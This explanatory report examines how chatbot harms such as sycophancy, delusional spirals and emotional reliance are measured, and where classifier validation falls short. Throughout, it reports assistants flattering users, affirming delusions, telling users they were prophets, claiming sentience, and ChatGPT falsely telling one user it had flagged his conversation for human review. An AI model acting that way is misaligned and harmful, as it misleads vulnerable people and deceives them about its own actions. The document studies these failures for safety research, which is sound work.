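| Action distortion potential | 47 | 113 | 6,000 |
| Vulnerability | 40 | 55 | 300 |
| Attachment | 150 | 450–500 | 1,200 |
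| Reliance and dependency | 150 | 450–500 | 2,500 |
| Authority projection | 175 | 8,500 | 3,900 |

About 1,140 conversations in the sample, or 0.076%, were rated severe for reality distortion. Sharma and colleagues calculate that this rate would mean about 76,000 such conversations a day on a service with 100 million conversations a day. Sycophantic validation was the most common way the assistant risked distorting a user's view of reality, and outright fabrication was rare.

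The rates vary widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of use. A platform's overall rate therefore depends heavily on how much of its use is software development. If a competitor reported twice Anthropic's rate, its assistant might be more sycophantic, or its users might just discuss relationships more often.

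"Potential" describes the conversation, not its effect on the user. Sharma and colleagues compare it to seeing a doctor, who controls prescriptions and shapes what patients understand about their own health. The potential for disempowerment is always present, but whether it harms the patient depends on how the doctor behaves.

Where the potential for distortion was moderate or severe, Opus also looked for signs in the transcript that the distortion had happened. It found "actualized" reality distortion in 0.048% of all conversations (about 720), actualized action distortion in 0.018% (about 270), and no actualized value judgment distortion. The researchers consider these rates likely lower bounds because some cases leave no sign in the transcript, but false positives would make the rates too high.

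The signs of a distorted belief included remarks such as "this makes so much sense". A user might write the same thing after Claude told them something true, so the label depends on Opus's judgment that the belief was false. Reality distortion most often concerned what other people think or feel, which neither Claude nor a human rater can look up.

### How well the ratings match a human's

Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of Opus's ratings fell within one level of a human's. This is less impressive than it sounds, because on a four-level scale, a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level whenever the human rating was none, mild or moderate, and would miss only the severe ones. That rater would score 90% if 10% of the human ratings were severe, and would match Opus's exact figure of 96.3% if 3.7% were.

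The researchers don't report how many human ratings fell at each level. They oversampled conversations that an earlier version of the classifier had rated severe, which makes the test harder for the lazy rater. But humans rated each conversation on all seven scales, and one chosen for severe attachment may well be "none" on most of the others. The usual precaution is to balance the test set by label. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) did this when validating a classifier of users' messages to chatbots, because agreement on one dominant label would otherwise inflate the result. It found only modest agreement between the classifier and human consensus, with kappas between 0.20 and 0.40 depending on the task.

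Exact agreement is a stricter measure, and Opus matched the human on 260 of 350 ratings (74.3%). The ratings covered 50 conversations, all labelled by one person, so it is impossible to tell whether the other 90 were Opus's mistakes, the human's mistakes or cases on which any two people would disagree. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the human slightly more often (75.7%), but the researchers chose Opus because it was off by two or more levels on only 13 ratings, compared with 34 for Sonnet.

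Because severe ratings are so rare, 50 test conversations are too few to rule out an error rate that could explain all of them. If none of the 110,233 conversations that passed the first screen were truly severe for reality distortion, Opus would have to mislabel only 1.03% of them to produce all 1,140 severe ratings. That is 0.076% of the whole sample, or one conversation in 1,300. Even if all 50 test conversations had been non-severe and Opus had labelled every one correctly, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 5.8%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. Lowering that limit to 1.03% would take about 290 non-severe conversations with no false alarms. To show that false alarms made up no more than about a tenth of the severe ratings, the researchers would need about 2,900.

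The "within one level" measure counts the most likely error, a rating one level off, as a success. Opus rated reality distortion as moderate about five times as often as severe. If it rated one in six truly moderate conversations a level too high, that alone would account for every severe rating. That error rate is plausible, since Opus and the human differed by exactly one level on 22% of the test ratings.

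Severe cases do appear to exist. Opus's summaries describe assistants that answered claims of surveillance with "SMOKING GUN" and told users that they were prophets, and random labelling errors would not produce such coherent patterns. However, the validation leaves the number of severe conversations uncertain, possibly by a large factor.

### Errors that the accuracy figures don't reveal

Grouping the flagged conversations gave the study some of its most useful evidence about its classifier. The authority projection scale was supposed to find users who treated Claude as a master, but it also picked up many who wanted Claude to call *them* master, some of whom had code comments reading "Problem solved, my master". This reversed pattern was the second most common of the five roles the researchers identified in conversations flagged on this scale. Severe authority projection was also about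 twice as common as moderate, whereas severe cases were the rarest on every other scale. That suggests the levels on this scale don't measure increasing amounts of one thing.

The vulnerability scale was hard to apply to fiction. One group of conversations flagged as moderate consisted of long role-plays about suicidal or abused characters. Two of the users mentioned their own distress or said they were using the story to work through trauma. It was unclear what the stories meant to the other users.

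The first screen could also discard relevant conversations. In a separate set of 5,000 conversations, it discarded 12% of those that the full classifiers rated moderate or severe on any scale. This test compares one Claude model with another, so it can't detect cases that both miss.

The 5,000 conversations also came from users who had pressed a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, which shares the conversation with Anthropic, as did the 50 that the human labelled. These conversations differ from ordinary traffic, since 21.6% of them passed the first screen, about three times the share in the main sample. Accuracy can change a great deal from one dataset to another. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) tested a filter for mental-health crises on two sets of messages. Its sensitivity was about the same on both, but its false-positive rate rose from 0.8% on one to 14.1%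 on the other. Opus might be more or less accurate on ordinary traffic than on conversations shared as feedback.

The labels for actualized distortion were tested much less. The researchers adjusted the prompts until the results matched their own judgment on "a handful" of positive examples. They argue that a classifier prone to false positives would have produced many of them in the larger dataset where they found those examples. That is evidence against a high error rate, but a lower one could still account for the whole result. The 720 conversations are a tenth of the roughly 7,200 that Opus rated moderate or severe for reality distortion. If the check wrongly flagged one in ten of those, it would produce the entire 0.048%, and a handful of good examples can't exclude that.

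Sharma and colleagues also found that distortion potential generally rose with each amplifying factor, which they take as support for using those factors as indicators of risk. This support is weaker than it appears because the same model rated both from the same transcript. A single desperate paragraph could raise both the vulnerability and reality distortion scores. Cronbach and Meehl's approach to construct validity would require a second measurement by other means, such as a questionnaire about the user's circumstances.

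If people read a random sample of the 1,140 severe conversations, they could count how many deserved the label, but the study's privacy rules prevented this. Automated classifiers processed the main sample without anyone reading the raw text, and the researchers saw only summaries of groups of conversations. That is a reasonable way to protect privacy, but it means nobody has measured the PPV of the flags behind the published rates. Anthropic could ask a sample of users for permission to read their conversations, although users with delusions about surveillance would probably be among the least likely to agree.

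### Why user ratings can't serve as the reference standard

A company could try to validate a screen against user satisfaction ratings, which it already collects, since people may dislike conversations that hurt them. Sharma and colleagues applied their classifiers to more than 500,000 conversations with thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from late 2024 to late 2025. They compared the share of thumbs-up ratings in flagged conversations with the share overall.

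The above-average ratings mentioned earlier held for all three kinds of distortion and across topics. If satisfaction were the reference standard, the screen would seem to perform worse than chance, because the conversations it flags tend to have higher ratings. But satisfaction may be a bad standard, since some users gave a thumbs-up after apparently adopting a false belief.

The below-average ratings for actualized action and value judgment distortion are weak evidence that satisfaction is a valid standard for even these harms, because Opus identified those cases largely from expressions of regret. When someone writes "I regretted it instantly" and then presses thumbs-down, the rating only repeats the opinion they wrote. The result for value judgments is also shaky because the researchers never found a true example to test that classifier on.

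Few users rate their conversations, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a franker answer. The ratings therefore don't establish that users prefer being misled. They are still unsuitable as a reference standard for harm, because such a standard has to get worse as harm increases, and ratings rise or fall depending on whether the user has noticed the harm.

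Automated approval scores don't solve the problem either. Developers train assistants using "preference models", which are trained to predict which answers people will favour. Sharma and colleagues generated up to 32 answers to each of 360 invented prompts and used a preference model to select the best. The model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but the answers it selected were disempowering about as often as those picked without it.

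The rated conversations also show moderate and severe potential increasing over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released new models. The researchers don't attribute the increase to those models. People may have become more willing to tell Claude about their troubles. The mix of feedback may also have changed. As Claude makes fewer basic mistakes, fewer people complain about them, so worrying conversations become a larger share of the feedback even if their number stays the same. A rising flag rate is worth investigating, but by itself it doesn't show that more people are being harmed.

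### OpenAI's estimates

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates for three kinds of worrying conversation on ChatGPT. The newsletter Platformer converted the percentages of users into numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users:

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
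| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

One person can show several kinds of sign, so adding up the rows would count some people more than once. The suicide percentage for users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the one for messages includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

Comparing the two columns suggests that roughly one in seven messages from users with signs of psychosis or mania shows such signs if these users write about as much as everyone else, or one in seventy if they write ten times as much. OpenAI has since said that signs of risk can be subtle and scattered through otherwise ordinary conversations, so a scan of individual messages may miss many of these users.

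OpenAI's estimate of emotional attachment comes closest to measuring harmful reliance. Its definition includes exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, obligations or well-being, although a transcript can rarely confirm the harm. The psychosis estimate is a less direct measure of harm caused by sycophancy because it includes users who describe a delusion whether ChatGPT encouraged the delusion, challenged it or persuaded them to see a doctor.

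OpenAI consulted more than 170 clinicians for this work and reports that they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time when rating ChatGPT's responses as desirable or undesirable. This agreement rate does not validate the prevalence estimates, because it does not measure whether users flagged for psychosis were psychotic. It is also not corrected for chance. If each clinician called half of the responses undesirable, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and the kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54. A less even split would make it lower. Clinicians also reviewed OpenAI's definitions, which is evidence of content validity.

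The same announcement reports that an update to GPT-5 reduced undesirable responses in real traffic by an estimated 65% for mental-health emergencies and about 80% for emotional reliance. These improvements won't necessarily show up in the prevalence figures, because the number of users in distress could stay the same even if ChatGPT answered them much better.

OpenAI warns that for events this rare, small differences in measurement can change the numbers significantly, and that future figures may not be directly comparable with past ones. A lower figure next time could therefore reflect either a safer product or a new definition. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users and describes new tests that simulate long conversations, but it doesn't update the three prevalence rates. If the October percentages still applied,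 about 630,000 people a week would show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 1.35 million would fall into each of the other two groups.

### How the definition changes the rate

Outside researchers can't repeat either company's scan, but they can study public collections of transcripts. McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, used a language model to find conversations about mental health among 620,699 ChatGPT conversations in WildChat, a public collection. The model scored each conversation from 0 to 2 on how central mental health was, how much the user was seeking help, whether it used clinical language and how severe the distress was.

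They then applied two definitions to the same transcripts, using the same classifier. The conservative definition required an identifiable real person who was explicitly seeking help with a psychological problem, and 0.21% of conversations met it. The expansive definition required only that mental health came up, even peripherally, and 4.90% met it, which is 23 times the conservative rate.

The researchers suggest that this explains why published figures differ so widely. OpenAI's figure of 0.01% of messages and a survey's finding that 72% of US teenagers had used AI companions may both be right, because they measure different things. The researchers recommend that future studies report three tiers separately: crises, requests for help framed in clinical terms, and broader emotional or interpersonal conversations.

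Their validation is better documented than most. Two people independently coded 370 randomly selected conversations as related to mental health or not. They agreed on 94% (kappa 0.65), and a third person settled the 22 disagreements. Against the final labels, the classifier had a sensitivity of 87%, a specificity of 95% and a PPV of 67%. These figures imply that about 39 of the 370 conversations were about mental health, and the classifier found 34 of them and wrongly flagged about 17 others. With so few positive cases, the true sensitivity could plausibly be from 73% to 94%.

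The accuracy figures don't fit the published rates. In a collection of this size, 95% specificity would produce up to 31,000 false flags, but only 30,394 conversations met even the expansive definition. The correction formula for false flags gives a true rate slightly below zero, which can't be right when the human coders put about a tenth of their sample in this category. Either the 370 conversations were unlike the rest, or the coders' yes-or-no question had a different threshold from the expansive definition.

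The 95% specificity can't apply to the conservative definition either, since a rate of 0.21% requires a specificity of at least 99.79%. McBain and colleagues don't report separate accuracy figures for that definition, although it comes closer to identifying people who need help. Neither published rate therefore has an error rate that clearly applies to it, even though the study includes a careful validation.

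Neither definition separates harmful conversations from helpful ones. A conversation in which ChatGPT talks someone through a panic attack counts the same as one in which it makes the panic worse.

### What agreement with human labels can establish

High agreement shows that a language model can label conversations in place of the people who wrote or learned the definition. This is useful because no team of people could read 1.5 million conversations. Modern models can label well when the definition is clear. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) tested a grader that decides whether a reply agrees with the user inappropriately. The grader matched the majority of three human labellers on 92% of 299 examples, while pairs of humans agreed on 94%.

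Even this result doesn't carry over to real traffic. The human majority judged 131 of the 299 replies to be inappropriate agreement, a far higher share than a company would expect in ordinary use. The published scores imply that the grader caught all 131 and wrongly flagged 24 of the other 168, a false-positive rate of 14%. If one reply in a hundred on a platform were inappropriate agreement, only about one flag in fifteen would be correct. A balanced test set prevents easy agreement with the human labels from inflating the score, but researchers still need a large random sample of traffic to learn how often a flag is right.

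A large enough sample would solve that problem, but the definition might still not capture anything that matters to the user. An earlier Anthropic scan shows how far a measure can be from what matters. Anthropic's *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025) covers about 4.5 million conversations from April 2025. Conversations involving advice, coaching, counselling or companionship tended to end slightly more positively than they began. Anthropic measured this by telling a model to rate only the emotion expressed and ignore the subject. The instructions give "I feel such peace thinking about death" as an example of a positive message.

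A human following the same instructions would also mark that message as positive, so the agreement would be perfect. The rule stops the model from rating every conversation about a sad subject as sad, and Anthropic is clear that it measures how people express themselves. But a clinician would want to ask that user some questions, while a chart of average sentiment would show them as an improvement.

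Revising a definition until raters agree can even make it a worse measure of harm. For the same scan, Anthropic revised its categories and prompts until Claude and the human raters agreed more than 80% of the time, with final agreement rates between 84% and 94% on 100 conversations. This is sensible practice, but the categories that survive it tend to be those that a reader can settle from the text, such as whether Claude pushed back. It is much harder to tell from the text whether the user was better off for it, and a team that drops or rewrites its least reliable labels will be tempted to drop that one first.

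Anthropic acknowledges that it can't directly confirm harm from what it observes. More labellers, better models and a higher kappa can't change this, because the human and the model are reading the same words. Anthropic suggests interviewing users, following them across several conversations and running randomized trials.

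## Logs from people who say they were harmed

Researchers can also connect transcripts with harm by studying the logs of people who say a chatbot harmed them. Moore and colleagues did this with 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 users. They studied "delusional spirals", which they describe in Stanford HAI's *AI's Delusional Spirals and What to Do About Them* as a pattern in which a user presents a grandiose, paranoid or imaginary idea, the model affirms it, and things escalate because the model never pushes back.

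### Who took part

The researchers advertised a survey between September 2025 and January 2026, asking volunteers to share their chat logs. Other logs came through the Human Line Project, a non-profit for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. Journalists referred some participants after investigating their stories.

These people almost certainly suffered serious harm. One died by suicide while messaging the chatbot, and reporters who referred some of them to the researchers corroborated the real-life events in those people's logs. But the researchers had no diagnoses or measures of mental health, so they could not tell how ill each person was or how much of the harm the chatbot caused.

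The study excluded logs that were not in English, were hard to parse, or showed no evidence of delusions under its own codes. The last exclusion is reasonable in a study of delusions, but it means the sample cannot be used to measure a screen's sensitivity. The exclusion removed people who reported harm but whose logs showed no delusions, and a delusion screen would miss those people. It also explains why every remaining log contained delusional content.

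The participants also contributed very unequal amounts of text. One log has 121,415 messages, or 31% of the total, and the smallest has 125. Moore and colleagues average their rates across participants so that the longest logs don't dominate, which changes the rates for some codes a lot. For example, chatbots expressed romantic interest in 9% of their messages to the average participant, but in about 22% of all messages pooled together. The pooled rate uses the count of 209,526 chatbot messages that *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) gives for nearly the same data. The sample size for any question about people is still 19.

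### What counted as sycophancy

The paper gives two figures for how often the chatbots were sycophantic. Markers of sycophancy appear in more than 80% of chatbot messages according to its text, but in more than 70% according to a figure caption and the researchers' own summary of the published version. The paper's tables don't show which is right because they list each code separately, and one message can match several. The most common code, positive affirmation, matches 65% of messages by itself, so either total is possible.

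The definitions matter more than the difference between 70% and 80%. Positive affirmation includes remarks like "Great idea" and reassurance without praise. Reflective summary, another of the sycophancy codes, covers messages that restate what the user said to show understanding, and it matched 36% of chatbot messages. Counsellors deliberately restate what people say, and so does anyone checking that they have understood a request. Neither code requires the assistant to go beyond what the facts or the user's interests warrant, so both will match many appropriate replies to people who are well.

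A third code is closer to the usual meaning of sycophancy. It covers claims that the user or their ideas have historical, cosmic or spiritual importance, such as "You birthed the age of conscious emergence." The annotator found it in 37.5% of chatbot messages, but human raters upheld only 4 of its 13 flags in the validation sample.

### How often the labels held up

The researchers measured the annotator's overall kappa of 0.566 against the human labels on a sample made up of, for each of the 28 codes, ten messages that the annotator had marked as matches and ten chosen at random. Matches are therefore much more common in this sample than in the logs.

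The random half gives a better idea of how often a flag is right. The annotator flagged 49 of those 280 messages, and the human majority agreed with 19 of the flags, a PPV of 39%. The humans found 25 matches in all, about half as many as the annotator. Many of the study's published rates may therefore be too high, even though these logs come from people whose conversations were full of the behaviour in question.

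The human majority was not always right either. When the researchers reviewed disagreements, they found that two of three raters had passed a message about the user's body and the earth that probably misrepresented what the chatbot could do. In another case, the annotator identified a message as a reflective summary and all three raters disagreed, but the researchers thought the annotator may have been right.

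Accuracy differed greatly between codes:

| Code | Flags upheld | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot expresses romantic interest | 11 of 12 | 0.90 |
| Chatbot implies or claims it is sentient | 13 of 14 | 0.89 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 9 of 12 | 0.49 |
| User endorses a delusion | 8 of 12 | 0.40 |
| Chatbot facilitates violence | 3 of 10 | 0.30 |
| Chatbot misrepresents its abilities | 5 of 14 | 0.25 |
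| Chatbot ascribes grand significance | 4 of 13 | 0.24 |

The paper's text gives a kappa of 0.08 for the code about misrepresented abilities, but its table gives 0.25. Agreement is poor either way. Each row is also based on only 20 messages, so the PPV estimates are imprecise. For example, eight correct flags out of 12 is compatible with a true PPV from 35% to 90%.

This uncertainty affects one of the study's most alarming findings, that chatbots encouraged users' violent thoughts in a third of cases (17% elsewhere in the paper). The researchers checked by hand that the users had expressed violent thoughts, but they don't report a similar check of the chatbots' replies, and only 3 of 10 flags for facilitating violence in the validation sample were correct. The label is probably more accurate for replies to violent messages, where real cases should be more common, but they don't report its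 accuracy on those replies.

The manual check of users' messages is the most convincing validation in the study because it covered every flag. Two researchers read all 81 messages that the annotator had flagged for suicidal thoughts and confirmed 69 of them (85%). They confirmed only 82 of the 133 flags for violent thoughts (62%), even with the stricter cut-off for these codes.

Checking only the flagged messages leaves the number of misses unknown, which leads to verification bias. The logs contain about 181,000 user messages. If the annotator missed a suicidal statement in one of every 2,000, there would be about 90 misses, more than the 69 confirmed cases. Moore and colleagues point out that people may use euphemisms for suicide, which an annotator can easily overlook.

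The confirmed cases make up about 0.04% of the users' messages, which is no higher than the 0.05% OpenAI estimated for all ChatGPT messages, though its definition was broader and included implicit signs. A count of alarming messages from harmed users is hard to interpret without the same count for other users.

### Role-play and fiction

People sometimes tell chatbots things they don't believe. In one example from the study's codebook, a user speaking as a character in a story describes designing a machine "to get more out of a system than you put in". Without the previous message, which shows that this is fiction, it sounds like a belief in perpetual motion. Another user's message about hanging turned out to be song lyrics. The annotator and one of the human raters both flagged a chatbot for facilitating violence in a message about blowing up "fake worlds for fun".

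Moore and colleagues revised their prompts many times to help the annotator distinguish role-play from sincere statements, but they say it can still confuse the two. This is partly because the annotator receives only the three preceding messages as context. If a user set up a story fifty messages earlier, the text it receives may not indicate that the story is fiction.

The delusion codes exclude fiction, and they exclude sexual role-play unless someone explicitly endorses a delusion, such as that the assistant is sentient. But the codes for romantic interest deliberately include role-play, so a user who writes a love scene with the chatbot can get the same label as one who has fallen in love with it.

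Excluding all fiction would miss some delusions that began there. One participant used the chatbot to write a screenplay, had it play a recurring character, and developed romantic feelings after it produced love letters. Another discussed science fiction with the chatbot and came to think they were a character with supernatural powers. A third wrote stories about cosmology and eventually came to believe the chatbot was a mystical being from those stories. These conversations may have no single message where the fiction stops.

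In this sample, an annotator that mistakes a line of fictional dialogue for a delusion would still flag the right person, because the user who wrote it did have delusions. On a whole platform, the people wrongly flagged by the same mistake would mostly be novelists and gamers. A study of harmed users can therefore make a screen look much more accurate than it would be in use.

### Why cases alone can't show accuracy

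Researchers cannot use this sample to measure a screen's specificity or likelihood ratio, because both depend on how often the screen flags unharmed people, and the sample contains none.

Suppose a marker of sycophancy appears in 80% of messages to harmed users and 60% of messages to users overall. The likelihood ratio for one marked message is then about 0.80 / 0.60, or 1.33, because harmed users are so rare that the overall rate is almost the same as the rate for unharmed users. With the base rate of 0.15% used earlier, seeing the marker would raise the probability that a user is harmed to only 0.20%. If the marker appeared in only 5% of messages overall, the likelihood ratio would be 16 and the probability would rise to 2.3%. A developer who knows only the 80% figure can't tell which case applies.

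Looking at a user's whole history could help, because a consistent difference between having 80% and 60% of messages marked is easy to see over hundreds of messages. How much it helps depends on how widely unharmed users vary. Suppose their shares of marked messages follow a bell curve centered on 60%, harmed users' shares follow one centered on 80%, and a company flags everyone above 80%. It will catch half of the harmed users. If the standard deviation among unharmed users is 5 percentage points, almost none of them will be flagged, and about 96% of flags will be right. If it is 15 points, about 9% of them will be flagged, and only 0.8% of flags will be right. The wider spread seems more realistic, since some people want encouragement with a novel and others want a formula for a spreadsheet.

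A related problem is selection on the outcome, which means choosing material because it contains the thing being measured. For example, *DelusionEval*, which replays parts of these logs to other models, uses stretches in which a chatbot had clearly shown a harmful behaviour. It also reran GPT-4o, the model behind at least 64% of the original replies. The rate of sycophancy fell from 62.2% in the original transcripts to 35.5% in the rerun, and delusional behaviour fell from 86.2% to 50.3%.

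The drop may have occurred without GPT-4o becoming safer, because a model's replies vary from one attempt to the next and the researchers had picked conversations in which the original replies were bad. They say they expected the drop for this reason. Anyone who compared a new model only with the original transcripts would see a similar improvement even if the new model were no better than GPT-4o. The same thing can happen when a company changes its assistant and replays its worst incidents.

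Selection also affects which kinds of harm a study can find. These 19 people had striking delusions and were willing to share their logs, and several had already appeared in the news. A screen that detects talk of telepathy and resurrection may look very sensitive when tested on them, yet miss someone who leaves a good job after a few flattering conversations about a business plan. This is spectrum bias, in which a test seems more accurate than it is because researchers tried it on extreme cases.

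Unusually easy controls cause spectrum bias too. If researchers compared these logs with requests for recipes and help with code, almost any classifier would separate them. *AI Psychosis* (2026) trained a classifier on Reddit posts from contrasting communities, half of them related to delusions. It reached a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.93 on held-out posts. People who labelled a sample matched the original grouping only 80% of the time. The classifier may therefore have partly learned how the communities write, which would help much less in telling a deluded user from one who enjoys discussing consciousness. The higher sensitivity that Spittal and colleagues found in self-harm studies with selected controls may have a similar cause.

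### The missing comparison group

Moore and colleagues write that their inventory "characterizes" what happened to their participants, and they don't suggest using it to "classify" logs as delusional or not. They recommend it only for broad statistics or for choosing messages for humans to check. They think companies could use it to flag worrying conversations, but say that avoiding many false positives remains a challenge.

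Researchers would need logs from unharmed people to find out whether the codes can pick out harmed users. Those people should have used the same model in the same months, exchanged a similar number of messages, and discussed similar things, such as spirituality, theories of physics or a romance with a fictional character. An interviewer who hadn't seen the logs would need to establish that these people were not worse off. The annotator and any human raters should then label both sets of logs without knowing which was which.

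In the 19 logs, conversations tended to continue more than twice as long after messages expressing romantic interest. If such messages keep people talking and the extra time causes harm, comparing only people with equally long histories would hide part of the difference. Researchers could report results both with and without matching on length.

A comparison group would also have to be fairly large. If a screen flagged none of 19 unharmed users, one for each case, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 15%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 unharmed users and no false flags. To estimate the PPV on a real platform, the researchers would then need to combine the likelihood ratio with a separate estimate of the base rate.

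The existing logs offer a partial substitute. Messages from 11 participants span 346 to 1,006 days, so researchers could compare the months before each person's spiral with the spiral itself. This would account for how that person normally writes, but it would not separate the effects of the spiral from those of model updates. Researchers would also have to decide when each spiral began without relying on the codes being tested.

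Comparison logs would also help show how users and chatbots influence each other. Mehta and colleagues used the annotator's labels from the same 19 people to predict whether each message would endorse a delusion. Their model fitted the data much better when it allowed earlier chatbot messages to influence the user as well as the reverse. A user's delusional message had a stronger initial effect on the chatbot than the chatbot's had on the user, but the effect faded faster, with a half-life of 0.46 turns compared with 0.81. They acknowledge that this pattern doesn't prove causation, because something else may influence both the user and the chatbot.

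Some of the pattern could come from the labeling. The annotator sees the chatbot's preceding reply when it labels a user's message. It is instructed to use earlier messages only to resolve ambiguity, but if a delusional reply makes the next user message seem more delusional, the model will show influence where there was none. Real mutual influence can also be harmless, as when two people write a ghost story together and build on each other's ideas. If the same pattern appeared in the logs of unharmed users, it would be a poor indicator of harm.

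Companies could supply many of the missing logs. Moore and colleagues ask them to share anonymized data on borderline cases, including worrying patterns of use that led to no reported harm. Users who reported no harm may still have been harmed, so researchers would need to follow up with some of them. The shared data could also be selective. Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who warns that companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them.

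### A million words from Allan Brooks

Adler tested a set of indicators on a known case, that of Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old Canadian business owner with no history of mental illness. In May 2025, Brooks spent about three weeks and 300 hours talking to ChatGPT. He came to believe he had discovered a form of mathematics powerful enough to take down the internet, and that the fate of the world depended on him. Nolan (2025) reports in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* that another chatbot, Google's Gemini, helped him break free of these beliefs.

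*Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyzes Brooks's transcript, with his permission. The transcript is longer than the seven Harry Potter books combined. Adler ran some of the classifiers that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had published in March 2025. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* (Zeff, 2025) reports the results for a sample of 200 messages. More than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks, and more than 90% affirmed his uniqueness.

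Landymore's *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* quotes Adler as concluding that if someone at OpenAI had been using these tools, "the concerning signs were there". Adler told Nolan that the company's classifiers could have detected the excessive validation, but that the signal was disconnected from the rest of its safety work. Zeff says it is unclear whether OpenAI was running the classifiers on conversations at the time. OpenAI responded that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the assistant responds to people in distress.

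Adler wants companies to regularly use such classifiers to scan for users at risk. He also suggests searching conversations by concept instead of by keyword, so that a company that learns of one kind of problem can look for others like it.

The results show that the classifiers can flag a serious case, and if they had missed this one, there would be little reason to consider them. But a single success is almost no evidence of sensitivity, because a screen that caught only one harmed user in twenty would still have a 5% chance of catching the one person it was tried on. Adler also knew how the case had ended before he ran the classifiers.

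The larger gap, also present in Moore and colleagues' study, is the lack of a comparison with unharmed users. One known case can't show how often the same classifiers flag messages to them. A rate of 85% for Brooks would be unremarkable if ChatGPT at the time agreed unwaveringly in 80% of its messages to everyone, but it would be a strong warning if the usual rate was 5%. Because the classifiers are public, outside researchers could begin to estimate the usual rate by running them on a collection such as WildChat. The best comparison would be long conversations with the same model from May 2025, which OpenAI is better placed to provide.

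Adler also recommends that companies encourage users to start new chats more often, make their assistants honest about what they can do, and staff their support teams properly. When Brooks realized that he had been misled, ChatGPT repeatedly told him that it had flagged the conversation for human review, which it could not do. He then wrote to OpenAI's support team, described a "severe psychological impact" and offered his transcripts. A reply explained how to change the name that ChatGPT used for him. OpenAI could have found this user through his message to support, without a classifier.

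## Logs linked to questionnaires about the same people

Researchers can also recruit ordinary users, collect their chat histories and give them all the same questionnaire. Some users will be doing badly and most won't, so the sample contains the comparison group that Moore and colleagues lacked. Three teams have done this and found small differences between the chats of people who are doing well and people who aren't. The one team that scored sycophancy directly found almost no difference in it between the two groups.

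### Depression scores and 187,093 conversations

Sehgal and colleagues recruited people in the US, UK and Canada in spring 2026 through Prolific, a website that pays volunteers to take part in research. The 766 participants used ChatGPT at least once a week, and the median participant had been active for 13 months. They donated 187,093 conversations and completed the PHQ-8 depression questionnaire, on which 195 of them scored 10 or more. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, labelled the conversations. The researchers then compared the two groups, counting each participant equally:

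| Measure | PHQ-8 below 10 | PHQ-8 of 10 or more | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about mental health | 3.1% | 5.7% | 0.36 |
| Conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. | 9.7% | 14.2% | 0.36 |
| Conversations showing loneliness or isolation | 0.8% | 2.2% | 0.38 |
| Conversations showing self-blame or worthlessness | 0.7% | 2.0% | 0.45 |
| Conversations seeking emotional support | 5.3% | 11.3% | 0.46 |
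| ChatGPT recommends a professional | 16.0% | 16.9% | 0.05 |
| Sycophancy total (1 to 5) | 3.83 | 3.86 | 0.08 |

The effect size d is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation. The last three rows come from subsets that overrepresent conversations about health.

Participants with more symptoms expressed more distress to ChatGPT than those with fewer, but its replies to the two groups were very similar. To measure sycophancy, GPT-4o mini read each whole conversation and rated eight statements, such as "The assistant showed excessive flattery", from 1 to 5. It scored all 23,257 conversations about health or mental health and 1,000 others. If the scores in both groups are normally distributed, a gap of 0.08 standard deviations gives an AUROC of about 0.52, barely better than guessing. Given sampling error, the true gap could be larger, but with groups of this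 size it is probably no more than a quarter of a standard deviation, which would give an AUROC of 0.57.

The total combines sub-scores for uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Uncritical agreement was higher among participants with more symptoms (1.58 compared with 1.42, d = 0.29). The other two were slightly higher too, but those differences could easily be due to chance. When the researchers adjusted for topic, ChatGPT model, date and participants' characteristics, the difference in uncritical agreement shrank to 0.06 points (standard error 0.07), which is indistinguishable from zero. They conclude that ChatGPT generally isn't more sycophantic toward people with depressive symptoms, but that these people have more of the conversations in which validation matters.

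The unadjusted difference is the relevant one for a company that only wants to find depressed users, because a screen can use topic as a clue, but a d of 0.29 gives an AUROC of only about 0.58. Researchers who want to know whether sycophancy makes people depressed have to adjust, although adjusting for topic could remove part of a real effect if flattery leads people to have more personal conversations.

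The published sycophancy scores are also inconsistent. In the group with fewer symptoms, the total of 3.83 is higher than all three sub-scores (1.42, 3.45 and 3.80), which is impossible if the total is an average of the same items. An agreement score of 1.42 out of 5 would also mean that ChatGPT rarely supported what users said. One possible explanation is that a higher agreement sub-score means less agreement. In that case, participants with more symptoms received slightly less uncritical agreement. The researchers describe all their model-generated labels as exploratory and unvalidated.

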